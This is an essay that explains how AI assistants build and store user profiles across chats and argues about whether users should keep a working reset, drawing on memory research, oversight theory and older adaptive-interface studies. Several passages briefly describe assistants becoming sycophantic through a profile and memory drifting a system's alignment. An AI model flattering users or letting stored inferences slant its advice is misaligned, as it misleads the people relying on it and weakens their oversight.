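# Should users keep the power to reset an AI assistant's picture of them?

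## How an assistant builds a picture of its user, and what a reset removes

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat services built around large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Until 2024, each new chat started without any information from earlier ones, so a user who had gone down a wrong path or typed something in a low moment could leave it behind by opening a new chat. The companies then added memory, which lets an assistant carry a profile of the user from chat to chat. The profile is everything the product has stored or inferred about that person and can use later, and opening a new chat does not remove it.

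Starting over used to take users no effort, and nobody had to design it. It now depends on a reset feature, which a company can build well, build badly or leave out. Should users keep a reset that works? How far should an assistant adapt to someone without telling them, and can the adaptation stay visible and reversible? The answers depend a good deal on how these products work, because "memory" is a slightly misleading word for what they do.

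### The model itself keeps nothing

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Chatting does not change them. The model receives text, called its context, and writes a continuation. Once the answer is finished, nothing from the exchange stays in the model.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface for programmers who call a model directly as "stateless", so a programmer who wants a third reply has to send the first two exchanges again along with the new message. The programmer can even make up the assistant's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them as it would from real ones. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers between requests, but the text is still kept outside the model, and the thread expires five minutes after the last request.

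A chat app does this resending without showing it to the user. Memory extends the process across chats. Software around the model keeps notes on the user and pastes them into the context of later conversations. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this external memory. The survey separates short-term memory, which is the recent conversation, from long-term memory, which builds up over many sessions and is more prone to overload and outdated content.

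There is a compact notation for this. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how stored memories can spoil an assistant's answers, write the profile of a user as a set of short statements, *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. One of them might be "the user is vegetarian". The user opens a new chat and types a query *q*. In the simplest design, which they say many deployed systems follow, the model receives the prompt

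*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text end to end. The answer *y* is then a random draw from the distribution that the model *f*, with weights θ, assigns to possible answers given that prompt: *y* ~ *f*θ(· | *p*).

Only *M* and *q* in this formula depend on the user; the weights are the same for everybody. If *M* is empty, the prompt is just *q*, and two strangers who type the same question get answers drawn from the same distribution. In principle, a reset sets *M* to ∅, the empty set, so later answers no longer depend on the product's earlier picture of the user.

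### From a chat to a profile, and back into a chat

Another call to a language model usually decides which parts of a conversation are worth keeping. *DimMem* (2026), a research design for an assistant's memory, includes the instructions given to the model at this step. The model must output only "structured memories with long-term value", each written as one complete sentence that makes sense by itself. The "profile" category covers a person's long-term characteristics, including their preferences, habits and beliefs, and the listed examples include abilities and "stable behavior patterns".

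People seldom state their stable behaviour patterns, so the model has to infer them, perhaps from one bad evening. The sentence it writes about the user need not show how little evidence supports it.

Products extract memories at different times. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as extracting them at each turn of the conversation and Claude at the end of a session, though Anthropic has since made Claude write memories during the chat as well.

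The form in which the product then stores the results matters a great deal to anyone who wants to undo them. Saved memories are separate notes in a list, which the user can read and delete one at a time. Synthesised memory is a running account that a background process keeps rewriting from many past chats. OpenAI calls its background process "dreaming". OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which the process later changes to say that the user went. In a list of saved notes, the same note would stay out of date until somebody corrected it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, tests whether systems cope with updates and deletions across sessions, as well as whether they recall facts.

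Rewriting keeps the profile current, but it makes any one sentence harder to trace to the chat it came from. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published parts of such a profile, which he obtained by asking ChatGPT to print the text it had received about him. It had sections on his response preferences, past topics and "helpful user insights", along with usage data, including an average conversation depth of 2.5 and 9 recent messages classed as "bad interaction quality". The model reproduced this text from its context, so it may contain small errors. Still, much of it is information that a user would never have typed into a list of facts about themselves.

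The software then selects what to add to the prompt. It can insert the whole profile every time, or pick out a part *M*_q that seems relevant to the query, so that the prompt becomes [*M*_q ‖ *q*]. Willison first guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats for relevant passages, then learned from an investigation by Johann Rehberger that it put a summary into every new chat, relevant or not. In September 2025, Claude instead began each chat blank and looked through old conversations with search tools whose use the user could see, as Willison reported from Shlok Khemani's reverse engineering. ChatGPT has since moved towards selection. OpenAI writes in its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the product looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response. Selection reduces irrelevant material in the prompt, but it also means that a stored statement can stay out of ten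 chats and turn up in the eleventh, which makes its influence harder to notice.

The last step is insertion. *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*, which relays an analysis by Manthan Gupta of an earlier ChatGPT system, gives the order of the blocks that reached the model with each message:

1. the system's instructions
2. the developer's instructions
3. data about the session
4. long-term facts about the user
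5. a summary of recent chats
6. the current chat
7. the user's latest message

Only the last two are on the user's screen.

All this can greatly improve an answer. OpenAI gives two replies to a question about what to buy for automatic flash exposure in an underwater photography setup. Without memory, the reply is a general checklist, with a note at the end that the exact parts depend on the camera, housing and strobe. With memory, the reply names the user's Sony camera and Nauticam housing and recommends a specific trigger. OpenAI picked the example to show the feature at its best, but the gain is real, and a user who empties *M* loses it.

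### How ChatGPT's memory changed

*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) announced a test of saved memories in February 2024, and OpenAI dates the launch to April of that year. When deciding what to save, the model relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. It saved a memory by sending a message to a tool called "bio". Willison found in ChatGPT's hidden instructions that the text then appeared in the context of later chats.

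On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats, at first for paying customers. The first version of dreaming arrived with that change and supplemented the saved list. OpenAI says it was never good enough to work on its own. In June 2026 the company made a new version of synthesised memory the main system, starting with paying users in the United States. It kept the saved list as a "legacy" option for accounts where that choice is available.

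Synthesizing a user's whole chat history is a design choice, but Anthropic has moved away from it. Its older system rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the 2026 replacement, which stores short topic files that users can open, edit or delete one by one.

### Where information about a user can sit

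Writing *M* as a single set hides an awkward fact, which is that a product can hold information about one person in seven places.

- The current chat. Everything in it goes back to the model with each new message, whatever the memory settings.
- Saved memories, the itemised notes.
- Synthesised memory, the account that the background process maintains.
- Past chats that the assistant can search. Anthropic gives this its own switch, separate from memory.
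- Standing instructions, which the user writes in the settings and which apply to every chat. ChatGPT calls them custom instructions.
- Connected files and apps, such as a document library or a Gmail account.
- The model's weights. OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user switches this off.

The weights contain no record of the user that anyone could open, and one person's chats are a tiny part of the data used to train them. But emptying *M* does not change the weights, so a user who wants a company never to train on a conversation needs a different control, and needs it before the conversation is used for training.

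The other places matter more from day to day because the same fact can be in several of them at once. Suppose someone mentions an illness in a chat. The product saves a note about it, the background process adds it to the summary, and an email in a connected account also mentions it. If the user deletes the note, the illness is still recorded in the chat, the summary and the email. OpenAI therefore tells users who want to remove something to delete it from every source where it appears.

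Old chats can also refill the profile after a reset. Each time the background process runs, it builds a new profile from the previous one and the history of past chats. A reset empties the profile, but if the process then reads the old chats again, the next profile may look much like the deleted one. OpenAI similarly warns that a user who turns memory off and later turns it on again may find that ChatGPT has created new memories from chats still in the history. For a reset to last, the old chats must also be deleted, or the process must ignore everything from before the reset. Searchable chats cause the same problem even without a background process, because the assistant can look up an old conversation when it is relevant to a question.

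### One question, five prompts

Suppose an assistant has stored six statements about a user. (The samples in *PersistBench* have between 4 and 16, so six is a modest profile.)

- *m*₁: The user teaches science at a secondary school.
- *m*₂: The user is vegetarian.
- *m*₃: The user has a mortgage and a two-year-old daughter.
- *m*₄: The user finds the new head of department hard to work with.
- *m*₅: The user has thought about retraining as a nurse.
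- *m*₆: The user tends to give up on things when they become difficult.

The user stated the first five, and the product inferred *m*₆ from a late-night chat about an evening course the user had dropped. There is also a standing instruction, *I*, to give short, direct answers. The user now types *q*: "I'm thinking of leaving my job. What should I consider?" The table leaves out the company's own instructions and assumes a simple product that inserts the whole profile and has chat search switched off.

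| Situation | What the model receives | What the product still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fresh chat | [*I* ‖ *m*₁ … *m*₆ ‖ *q*] | All six statements |
| Unpersonalised chat | [*q*] | All six statements |
| Memory paused | [*I* ‖ *q*] | All six statements |
| After deleting *m*₆ | [*I* ‖ *m*₁ … *m*₅ ‖ *q*] | Five statements, and the chat behind *m*₆ |
| After a full reset | [*I* ‖ *q*] | No statements, but the instruction and perhaps the old chats |

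In the ordinary fresh chat, the model can use the mortgage and the child, which any sensible adviser would ask about. It also receives *m*₂, which is irrelevant, and *m*₆, which might be relevant. With *m*₆ in the prompt, the model could treat a reasonable wish to leave a bad workplace as another case of giving up. The user has typed one line about a job and may not know that *m*₆ is there.

An unpersonalised chat receives neither the profile nor the standing instruction. The advice will be generic unless the user types in the relevant facts, in which case the user chooses which facts count. The stored data doesn't change, so the next ordinary chat will receive all six statements again.

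If the assistant stores its memories as an itemised list, deleting *m*₆ is a good way to remove that one judgement. But the chat about the evening course is still in the history, so the background process may write the same judgement again in other words. A synthesised profile may have no separate *m*₆ to delete, only half a sentence in a paragraph about a teacher who worries about money and loses heart easily. The user then has to find that half-sentence and rewrite it.

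A pause and a full reset give the model the same prompt here, but they differ in what happens afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, pausing keeps the existing memories without using them or adding to them, while resetting deletes them permanently. Chats held during a pause stay out of memory even after the user switches it back on. If the teacher pauses memory, the memories of the mortgage and the daughter can be restored next week, along with *m*₆. After a reset, the teacher will have to explain the mortgage and the daughter again, but *m*₆ will be gone unless something refills the profile.

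A reset also has little effect on a chat that is already open. If the assistant has remarked earlier in the chat that the user tends to give up on things, that remark stays in the conversation and goes back to the model with every new message. So the user needs to reset the profile and then start a new chat.

Menu names don't reliably show which of these prompts the model receives. According to an older OpenAI help page, ChatGPT's Temporary Chat was presented as a "blank slate" but still followed custom instructions, so the model received [*I* ‖ *q*] where a user might have expected [*q*]. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, temporary chats have also left out custom instructions by default, but users can choose a personalised version. The model can then use the whole profile, but the chat adds nothing to memory unless the user saves it.

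## Arguments for and against a user-held reset

The main argument for letting users keep a reset is that it gives them oversight of a system that draws conclusions about them. Oversight usually means a professional supervising a machine, such as an admissions committee member who can overrule software that assesses applicants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system, which can include reversing its faulty decisions. A user of an AI assistant is in much the same position, except that they haven't been trained for the job and the decisions are about their own life.

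A working reset lets users compare the assistant's answers with and without its profile of them, although an unpersonalised chat allows the same comparison without deleting anything. If something in the profile has misled the assistant, a reset removes it. Users can also leave an unwanted relationship with an assistant, such as one that became a nightly confidant during a bad winter, without changing provider and losing their subscription and connected files. Leaving that relationship for good requires deleting the profile.

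The argument depends on five premises:

- A profile can affect answers in ways the user would object to, and the company cannot catch all of these before release.
- The reset really ends the profile's influence.
- The user can find out that something is wrong.
- Gentler remedies, such as correcting the assistant in the chat, sometimes fail.
- The user is able to use the reset, and wants to.

### Untested profiles and broken stop buttons

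A company can test a model before release, but not with every profile that will later appear in the prompt. Herd (2025) goes further in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, arguing that a system with memory picks up new beliefs after release, and that some of these change how it applies the values it already had. This can change its alignment, meaning the fit between what it does and what people want from it. For instance, a system trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, and store that conclusion. It would then apply the same trained values very differently.

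Herd was writing about future AI agents that direct their own learning, and the evidence in the post is anecdotal. But the case for a reset requires only that two users with different profiles send different text to the same model, and that nobody at the company has checked what the model does with either text. Herd adds that the learning that shifts alignment seems hard to separate from the learning that makes a system useful. If developers can't separate the two in advance, users have a reason to want a control that removes everything.

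Whether a reset works depends on its design. Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, and they warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that malfunctions. A reset is close to a pseudo-option if it lets the profile refill from old chats. Records that a company keeps for safety reasons may also outlast a reset.

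A control can also disappear when a company changes the form of the memory. Willison complained in 2025 that ChatGPT's newer memory took away his ability to browse the old list of notes and delete the unhelpful ones. He tries a lot of silly things with these models, and he did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his other work. So the argument for a reset supports only resets that remove the profile and keep it removed.

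### How many answers it takes to see a difference

A supervisor also needs what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. Users can get this knowledge most directly by comparing answers with and without personalisation. The teacher who is thinking of leaving a job could ask whether a plan is good, once in a new personalised chat and once in an unpersonalised one. If the assistant approves of the plan only in the personalised chat, the profile may have made it agreeable, but the difference alone doesn't prove it.

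But answers are random draws, so the two might have differed anyway. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes simulations in which 15 models received the same instruction many times. When the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns, performance differed by 50 percentage points on average between the best and worst runs. Setting the models' randomness control to its lowest value still left a gap of around 30 points in the two models tested. Results were much steadier when the complete instruction came in a single message, so a user who wants to compare answers should put the whole question into one message.

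In an invented example, the teacher asks the question ten times in fresh personalised chats and ten times in unpersonalised ones. Eight of the personalised answers approve of the plan, compared with three of the unpersonalised ones. That looks like a big difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the profile had no effect.

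There are 11 approvals among 20 answers. If the profile makes no difference, every way of distributing the 11 approvals over the 20 answers is equally likely, and there are 167,960 ways. In 5,860 of them, the personalised group gets eight or more approvals. In another 5,860, the unpersonalised group does. So

*p* = (5,860 + 5,860) / 167,960 ≈ 0.07

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. This just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, but it is not evidence that the profile has no effect. If the same proportions held for 20 answers of each kind (16 approvals against 6), the probability would drop to about 0.4%.

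A single pair gives the teacher far less evidence. If the true approval rates were 80% with the profile and 30% without it, one pair would show the suspicious pattern (approval with the profile, none without) with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If both rates were 55%, it would still show that pattern with probability 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Seeing the pattern once should therefore make the teacher only somewhat more suspicious. Very large effects take fewer chats to detect. If all four chats with the profile end in approval and none of the four without it do, *p* ≈ 0.03.

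Even a reliable difference doesn't show which answer is better. The personalised chats include the mortgage and the two-year-old, which are good reasons to judge the plan differently. The teacher could run a third set of chats, unpersonalised, and type in the relevant facts but leave out the inferred judgement that the user gives up when things become difficult. If the answers match the personalised ones, the stated facts probably explain the difference. If they don't, either something else in the profile or the standing instruction is affecting the advice. Some people ask a second chatbot instead, but this changes the model as well as the profile.

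Few people will run twenty chats about anything, but they can also read the reasons an assistant gives. If an answer mentions the user's habit of giving up, the user can tell without statistics that the assistant drew on its picture of them. Counting across chats matters for influences that never show up in the wording, which are hard to find by any method.

### Starting again, or repairing the profile

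Correcting the assistant in the chat isn't enough, partly because the wrong text stays in the context along with the correction. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* compares several ways of giving a model the same information on four kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 on average when all the pieces of an instruction arrived in one message, and 59.1 when they arrived one per turn. The score rose to only 65.3 when the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, and to only 76.6 with a full recap at the end. One cause the study identifies is that models rely too much on their own earlier wrong answers.

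The study's advice to users is to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation. GPT-4o is an old model, and the size of the gap may be different for its successors. The tests also concern text in a single conversation, so they support the case for a profile reset only by analogy. Still, the advice depends on a new conversation leaving the old mistake behind, which doesn't happen when the mistake is in the profile.

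One objection to a reset is that it also discards everything the assistant had understood correctly. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, add that a restart may lead to the same failure again. They propose selective repair, and their method, Loci, is the best-developed alternative to a full reset.

Loci treats a conversation as a series of updates, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. In their example, an assistant asks about departure times, the user replies "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records the opposite, so the right flight drops out of consideration. When the user later rejects a proposed flight, the method assigns a belief *b*(*x*) to every remaining possibility *x*. The score of update *i* is the total belief in the possibilities that this update excludes:

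*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), summed over every *x* that update *i* rules out

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after the rejection the method gives 0.6 to one evening flight, 0.3 to another, and 0.1 to a morning flight with a stop. The update "before 6 p.m." excludes both evening flights, so it scores 0.9. The update "direct flights only" excludes only the morning flight, so it scores 0.1. Loci removes updates with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps those with low scores.

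Morosini and colleagues tested this with deliberately inserted errors. At the highest error rate, Loci ranked a wrong update first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best competing method. In free-form conversations, where errors arose naturally, Loci reached the right answer with 46–79% fewer additional turns than the strongest alternative, depending on the domain.

Selective repair is clearly better than a reset for an assistant that has misread a travel request, but it is harder to apply to a profile. Loci starts from a visible failure, when the user rejects a proposal, but a person who receives plausible but slanted career advice may never reject anything. Loci also needs a record of separate updates, which a synthesised profile may not provide. Finally, the possible flights are finite and easy to list, unlike the things that might be true of a teacher who is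 unhappy at work.

A pause also answers part of the objection about lost context, because the user can try the assistant without the profile and then restore it. Permanent deletion therefore doesn't have to be the first step, although a pause doesn't help someone who wants the record gone. A reset is then most useful as a fallback for users who can tell that something is wrong but can't find the sentence responsible, or who no longer trust the list they are looking at.

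### A debate from 1997

Computer scientists argued about software that learns its users' habits long before there were chatbots. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents a debate held at two conferences between Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which users act on visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. He demonstrated a film catalogue that displayed some 1,500 films as dots on a chart, with sliders that updated the chart within a tenth of a second. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without being asked. One of her examples, Letizia, tracked a person's web browsing and searched ahead for pages they might like. For someone who read a lot about scuba diving,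 it would point out the scuba pages on an entertainment site.

Maes argued that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the details to a mechanic and accept some loss of control as long as the work was satisfactory. Shneiderman replied that people take responsibility for what they do with a computer only when they understand it and can predict what it will do. He had trouble with words such as "intelligent" and "agent" because he thought they led designers to neglect the interface.

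Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must never feel out of control, and that they must be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman conceded that adaptation could be useful "below the table". A car engine, for example, adjusts itself to the temperature and the fuel mixture, and drivers don't need to know because the car still goes when they press the pedal. Shneiderman objected to adaptation that makes it harder for users to predict what will happen.

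This is a good test for hidden adaptation in AI assistants, but only some uses of a profile pass it. If an assistant remembers that the teacher works in centimetres and silently uses them, the adaptation is like the engine and does no harm. But an assistant's main product is its answer, so when the profile changes the advice, the adaptation is no longer in the background. An unpersonalised chat is the modern equivalent of bypassing the agent, so even Maes's side of the debate supports at least that control.

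Maes also limited her claim to cases where errors do little harm. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, she said, it is no big deal. People now ask assistants about illnesses, marriages and jobs, where a wrong suggestion can do a great deal of harm, so her defence of learning agents doesn't automatically extend to these questions.

Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague took pictures with it while the two were speaking, and nearly all of them came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was usually the poster behind the speakers. The colleague didn't know this, and nobody could see the problem while there was still time to take another picture. Shneiderman found out only when he went through the slides. He put some of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, some on the colleague,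 and perhaps some on the manufacturer for not providing feedback.

### Is predictability the right thing to ask for?

Henry Lieberman, who built Letizia, later questioned Shneiderman's standard in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (2009). He points out that ordinary software is already unpredictable. For example, users can't say exactly where a picture will land when they insert it into a Microsoft Word document. He argues that reasonable behaviour is a better criterion for complicated programs than predictability alone, and that a program that learns may even become more predictable to the person it has learned from.

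Lieberman is right that exact prediction is too much to ask. Nobody can foresee the wording of a chatbot's answer, with or without a profile. But the Word example leaves out that users can tolerate the unpredictability because they see the misplaced picture immediately and can move it or undo the insertion. Slanted advice doesn't look wrong in the way a misplaced picture does. Lieberman himself says that such programs must be able to explain what they did and why, which would make the slant somewhat easier to see.

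Lieberman also notes that programs that learn may need to be "trained up" before their benefits appear, so they can do badly in short comparisons with conventional software. This counts against frequent resets, because each one makes the assistant start that training again. The teacher's experiment is also a short comparison, and twenty chats about one question would miss whatever the profile contributes over a year of lesson planning.

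Jameson (2005) argues in *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals* that designers of adaptive systems should anticipate side effects, just as developers of a new medicine do. He names five goals that adaptation often threatens: predictability (together with comprehensibility), control, unobtrusiveness, privacy, and breadth of experience, which suffers when a system takes over work through which the user would have come across new things. A measure that helps with one goal can harm another. If the assistant asks permission every time it uses a memory, the user gains control but becomes annoyed by the interruptions. A readable profile makes the assistant easier to understand, but it also lets anyone who borrows the laptop learn about the user.

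On this account, a reset improves control, can improve privacy, and may broaden the user's experience by removing old assumptions about what they like. But the user has to explain things again, and for a while the assistant may be less predictable to someone who had grown used to it. Jameson distinguishes control over specific behaviours, over the content of the user model (his term for what this field now calls a profile), and over the system's overall mode of operation. Respective examples are telling the assistant to keep an answer short, deleting one memory, and opening an unpersonalised chat. A product could offer any one of these without the others.

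The best balance, in his view, can differ sharply between users and between situations. That is a reason to give people a choice, and it makes any single default hard to defend as right for everyone. Experiments on adaptive interfaces have quantified some of the value of predictability, but they can't establish how much privacy a particular person should trade for convenience.

### When to adapt without asking

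A user can't approve every small adaptation, so an assistant needs a rule for when to adapt without asking. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed one based on expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz used it in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing.

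Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G*, given the evidence. The program can act (*A*) or not act (¬*A*), and each of the four combinations has a utility *u*. Then

expected utility of acting = *p* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

expected utility of not acting = *p* · *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

Now write *b* for the gain from acting when the guess is right, which is *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*). Write *c* for the loss from acting when it is wrong, which is *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*). Acting is better than not acting when

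*p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

and solving for *p* gives the rule

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, a wrong adaptation does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the user can see the error and easily undo it, the loss might fall to *c* = 1, which would lower the threshold to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is general, so an assistant can adapt more freely without asking when its mistakes are easier to reverse.

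Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the teacher tends to give up and that this matters to the question about the job. With *c* = 4, using the statement has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. With *c* = 1, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. So using the guess helps on average if the teacher will see it and can dismiss it, and does harm on average otherwise.

Horvitz also considered asking the user as a third option. Suppose a question inconveniences the user by a small amount *k*, whatever the answer, and always prevents the mistake. Asking beats doing nothing when *p* > *k*/*b*, and acting beats asking when *p* > 1 − *k*/*c*. With *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *k* = 0.2, the assistant should do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.95, and act only above 0.95. With *c* = 1, it can act above 0.8. On these figures, the assistant should ask the teacher about the statement in both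 cases ("Is this like the evening course, or different?"), because a question is a small inconvenience compared with bad advice.

LookOut had advantages that a chatbot lacks. Horvitz initially trained the version he describes on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it could check its guesses against whether users then opened the calendar. An assistant has no comparable event to show that it has misjudged someone's character. LookOut also let users set the utilities or the thresholds. Without those settings, the company decides how bad an error is, and a company that profits from engagement may treat a flattering mistake as less serious than the user would.

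The rule also covers one action at a time, whereas a statement in a profile can affect a hundred chats. If the statement is wrong, the losses add up across those chats until somebody removes it. This strengthens the case for a reset and for a high threshold before the assistant saves a judgement about a person.

### Users who are busy, or content

A reset burdens users, who have to remember that the profile exists, consider now and then whether it is distorting the answers, and decide what to do about it. Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors' minds wander when their work is too dull, and supervising one's own chatbot is dull work. This burden is limited, because a full reset takes less work than reviewing a long profile line by line, and people who never want one can ignore it. But the burden also depends on how easy the assistant is to understand. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman said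 that operators of cockpits and control rooms switch off automatic systems, including potentially helpful ones, when they are unsure what the systems will do. Users of an opaque assistant may likewise delete a good profile because they can't tell whether it is good.

A more serious difficulty is that a reset doesn't help people who don't notice a problem. Sycophancy makes this especially likely, because users have little reason to delete a profile that makes the assistant agree with them too readily. Such users lack epistemic access, and may also lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, which here would mean wanting accurate advice more than pleasant advice. Someone who relies on the assistant every night may recognise the problem and still be unable to give up the familiar version, which is a failure of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense. The premise that users are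 able and willing to use a reset is therefore the weakest of the five.

An extension of Horvitz's rule makes it possible to see how much this matters. Let *d* be the probability that a user notices a wrong adaptation and undoes it. Keep the earlier figures, so that the loss is 1 if they do and 4 if they don't. The average loss is then 4 − 3*d*, and the threshold for adapting becomes

(4 − 3*d*) / (5 − 3*d*)

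This value is 0.8 if no users notice, about 0.76 if one in four do, and falls to 0.57 only if nine in ten do. So a reset that most people never think to use barely changes how cautious an assistant should be. A visible notice that a memory has affected the answer, or an easy way to see the answer without it, could raise *d*, the share of users who notice.

A remaining worry is that a company will offer a reset in place of a good default. It could save dubious inferences about everyone and tell anyone who complains that they were free to delete them. Sterz and colleagues report a similar criticism of human oversight in general, that it may serve mainly to legitimise imperfect AI systems. A good answer comes from their own account, in which they argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. A company that offers a reset without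 showing users what it has inferred gives them causal power but not epistemic access, so it can't claim to have handed over responsibility as well. If the teacher never learns that the assistant has recorded them as someone who gives up, whoever let that sentence into the prompt is at fault for the advice that follows.

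## Laboratory experiments on interfaces that adapt to their users

The older experiments on software that adapts to individual users mostly concern menus and toolbars. Menus are very different from AI assistants, but they let researchers measure things that are hard to measure in a conversation, such as how often the adaptation was right and how many seconds it saved. Researchers distinguish adaptive interfaces, which change themselves to suit the user, from adaptable ones, which the user changes. By these definitions, an assistant's synthesised memory is adaptive and its standing instructions are adaptable.

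### Menus that rearranged themselves

Witten, Greenberg and Cleary (1983), in *Personalizable Directories*, described a large telephone directory that people searched through a series of menus. The program modelled each person's use of the directory so that the names they looked up most took fewer selections to reach. Greenberg and Witten tested the idea on users in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces* (1985) and found that the adaptive directory was faster than a fixed one. They called their system "highly constrained" and did not expect the result to hold for every interface, but their finding refuted the claim that adaptation could never work.

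Four years later, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) tested a different design in *Dynamic versus static menus*. Each of 63 people did 12 tasks with a menu in a fixed order and 12 with a menu that kept moving the most frequently selected items to the top. People who started with the reordering menu were significantly slower on their first 12 tasks than people who started with the fixed one. On the second 12, the type of menu made no difference to speed, but 81% of people still preferred the fixed menu.

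Sears had meanwhile been working with Shneiderman on a compromise, the split menu. It has a short top section for the few items a person uses most, and both sections keep a familiar order, such as alphabetical. In *Split Menus* (1994), Sears and Shneiderman tested it on font menus with 17 users at two workplaces, the University of Maryland and a NASA centre. They recorded selections for four weeks, rearranged the menus once, and recorded for five more weeks. Average selection times fell by 17% to 58%, depending on the site and the program. There was no control group, so practice may explain some of the gain, although many of the users had used the alphabetical menus for years.

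A laboratory experiment with 36 people gave firmer evidence. Each person made 100 selections from each of nine 15-word menus, which were alphabetical, split, or ordered entirely by frequency. Split menus were never significantly slower than alphabetical ones, and they were clearly faster when the favourite items would otherwise have been near the bottom. Frequency-ordered menus were also faster than alphabetical ones in that case, but people disliked their apparently random arrangement. They ranked split menus first and frequency-ordered menus last.

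Sears and Shneiderman also worked out when a split menu pays. Moving some items up pushes the rest down, so the average saving per selection has a gain and a loss:

saving = *s*_H · Σ *f*(*x*) · [log₂ *L*_T(*x*) − log₂ *L*_S(*x*)], summed over the favourites,
 + *s*_L · Σ *f*(*x*) · [*L*_T(*x*) − *L*_S(*x*)], summed over all other items

Here *f*(*x*) is the share of selections that go to item *x*, and *L*_T and *L*_S are its positions in the traditional and the split menu. The formula uses a logarithm because people know where their favourites are and move the cursor straight to them, and the time this takes grows slowly with distance. People scan for unfamiliar items one by one, so the time to find those items grows in proportion to position. The experiment gave *s*_H = 0.199 seconds and *s*_L = 0.042 seconds.

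In one of the experiment's arrangements, three favourites at positions 11, 13 and 15 accounted for 24%, 20% and 16% of selections. Moving them to the top should save about 0.35 seconds per selection, but it pushes the other items down by up to four places (three favourites and a dividing line), which loses about 0.06 seconds. The predicted net saving is about 0.28 seconds, close to the measured 0.25. If the favourites start at positions 1, 3 and 5, the same calculation gives a saving of only 0.02 seconds. Adaptation therefore has to move frequently used items a long way before the time saved clearly outweighs the time lost on the others.

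### Office shortens its menus

The best-known commercial attempt came with Microsoft Office 2000. Its menus opened in a short version containing only popular commands. The full menu appeared after a few seconds or when the user clicked an arrow at the bottom. The short version added commands the person used and dropped those they did not use.

A member of Microsoft's Office team later explained in *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)* why Office's adaptive menus failed. People use very different features, so no default short menu suited everyone. If a command was missing, the user had to scan the menu twice, because the hidden items appeared among the visible ones instead of below them. The algorithm was also often wrong, so a command visible on Monday could be hidden on Wednesday. Most customers turned the feature off, along with a similar one for toolbars.

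Office had a reset button that deleted the record of the commands a person had used and restored the default menus, according to GCFGlobal's tutorial *Office 2003 Basics*. But users could not view or edit that record. The reset also left the adaptation running, so the menus would start shifting again as soon as the person went back to work. Anyone who disliked the shifting itself had to turn the adaptation off. Microsoft eventually abandoned adaptive menus. It wrote in *designing against a degrading experience* that its goal for Office 2007 was an interface that would look the same on day 101 as on day 1, with each feature in only one place.

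### Letting users do the adapting

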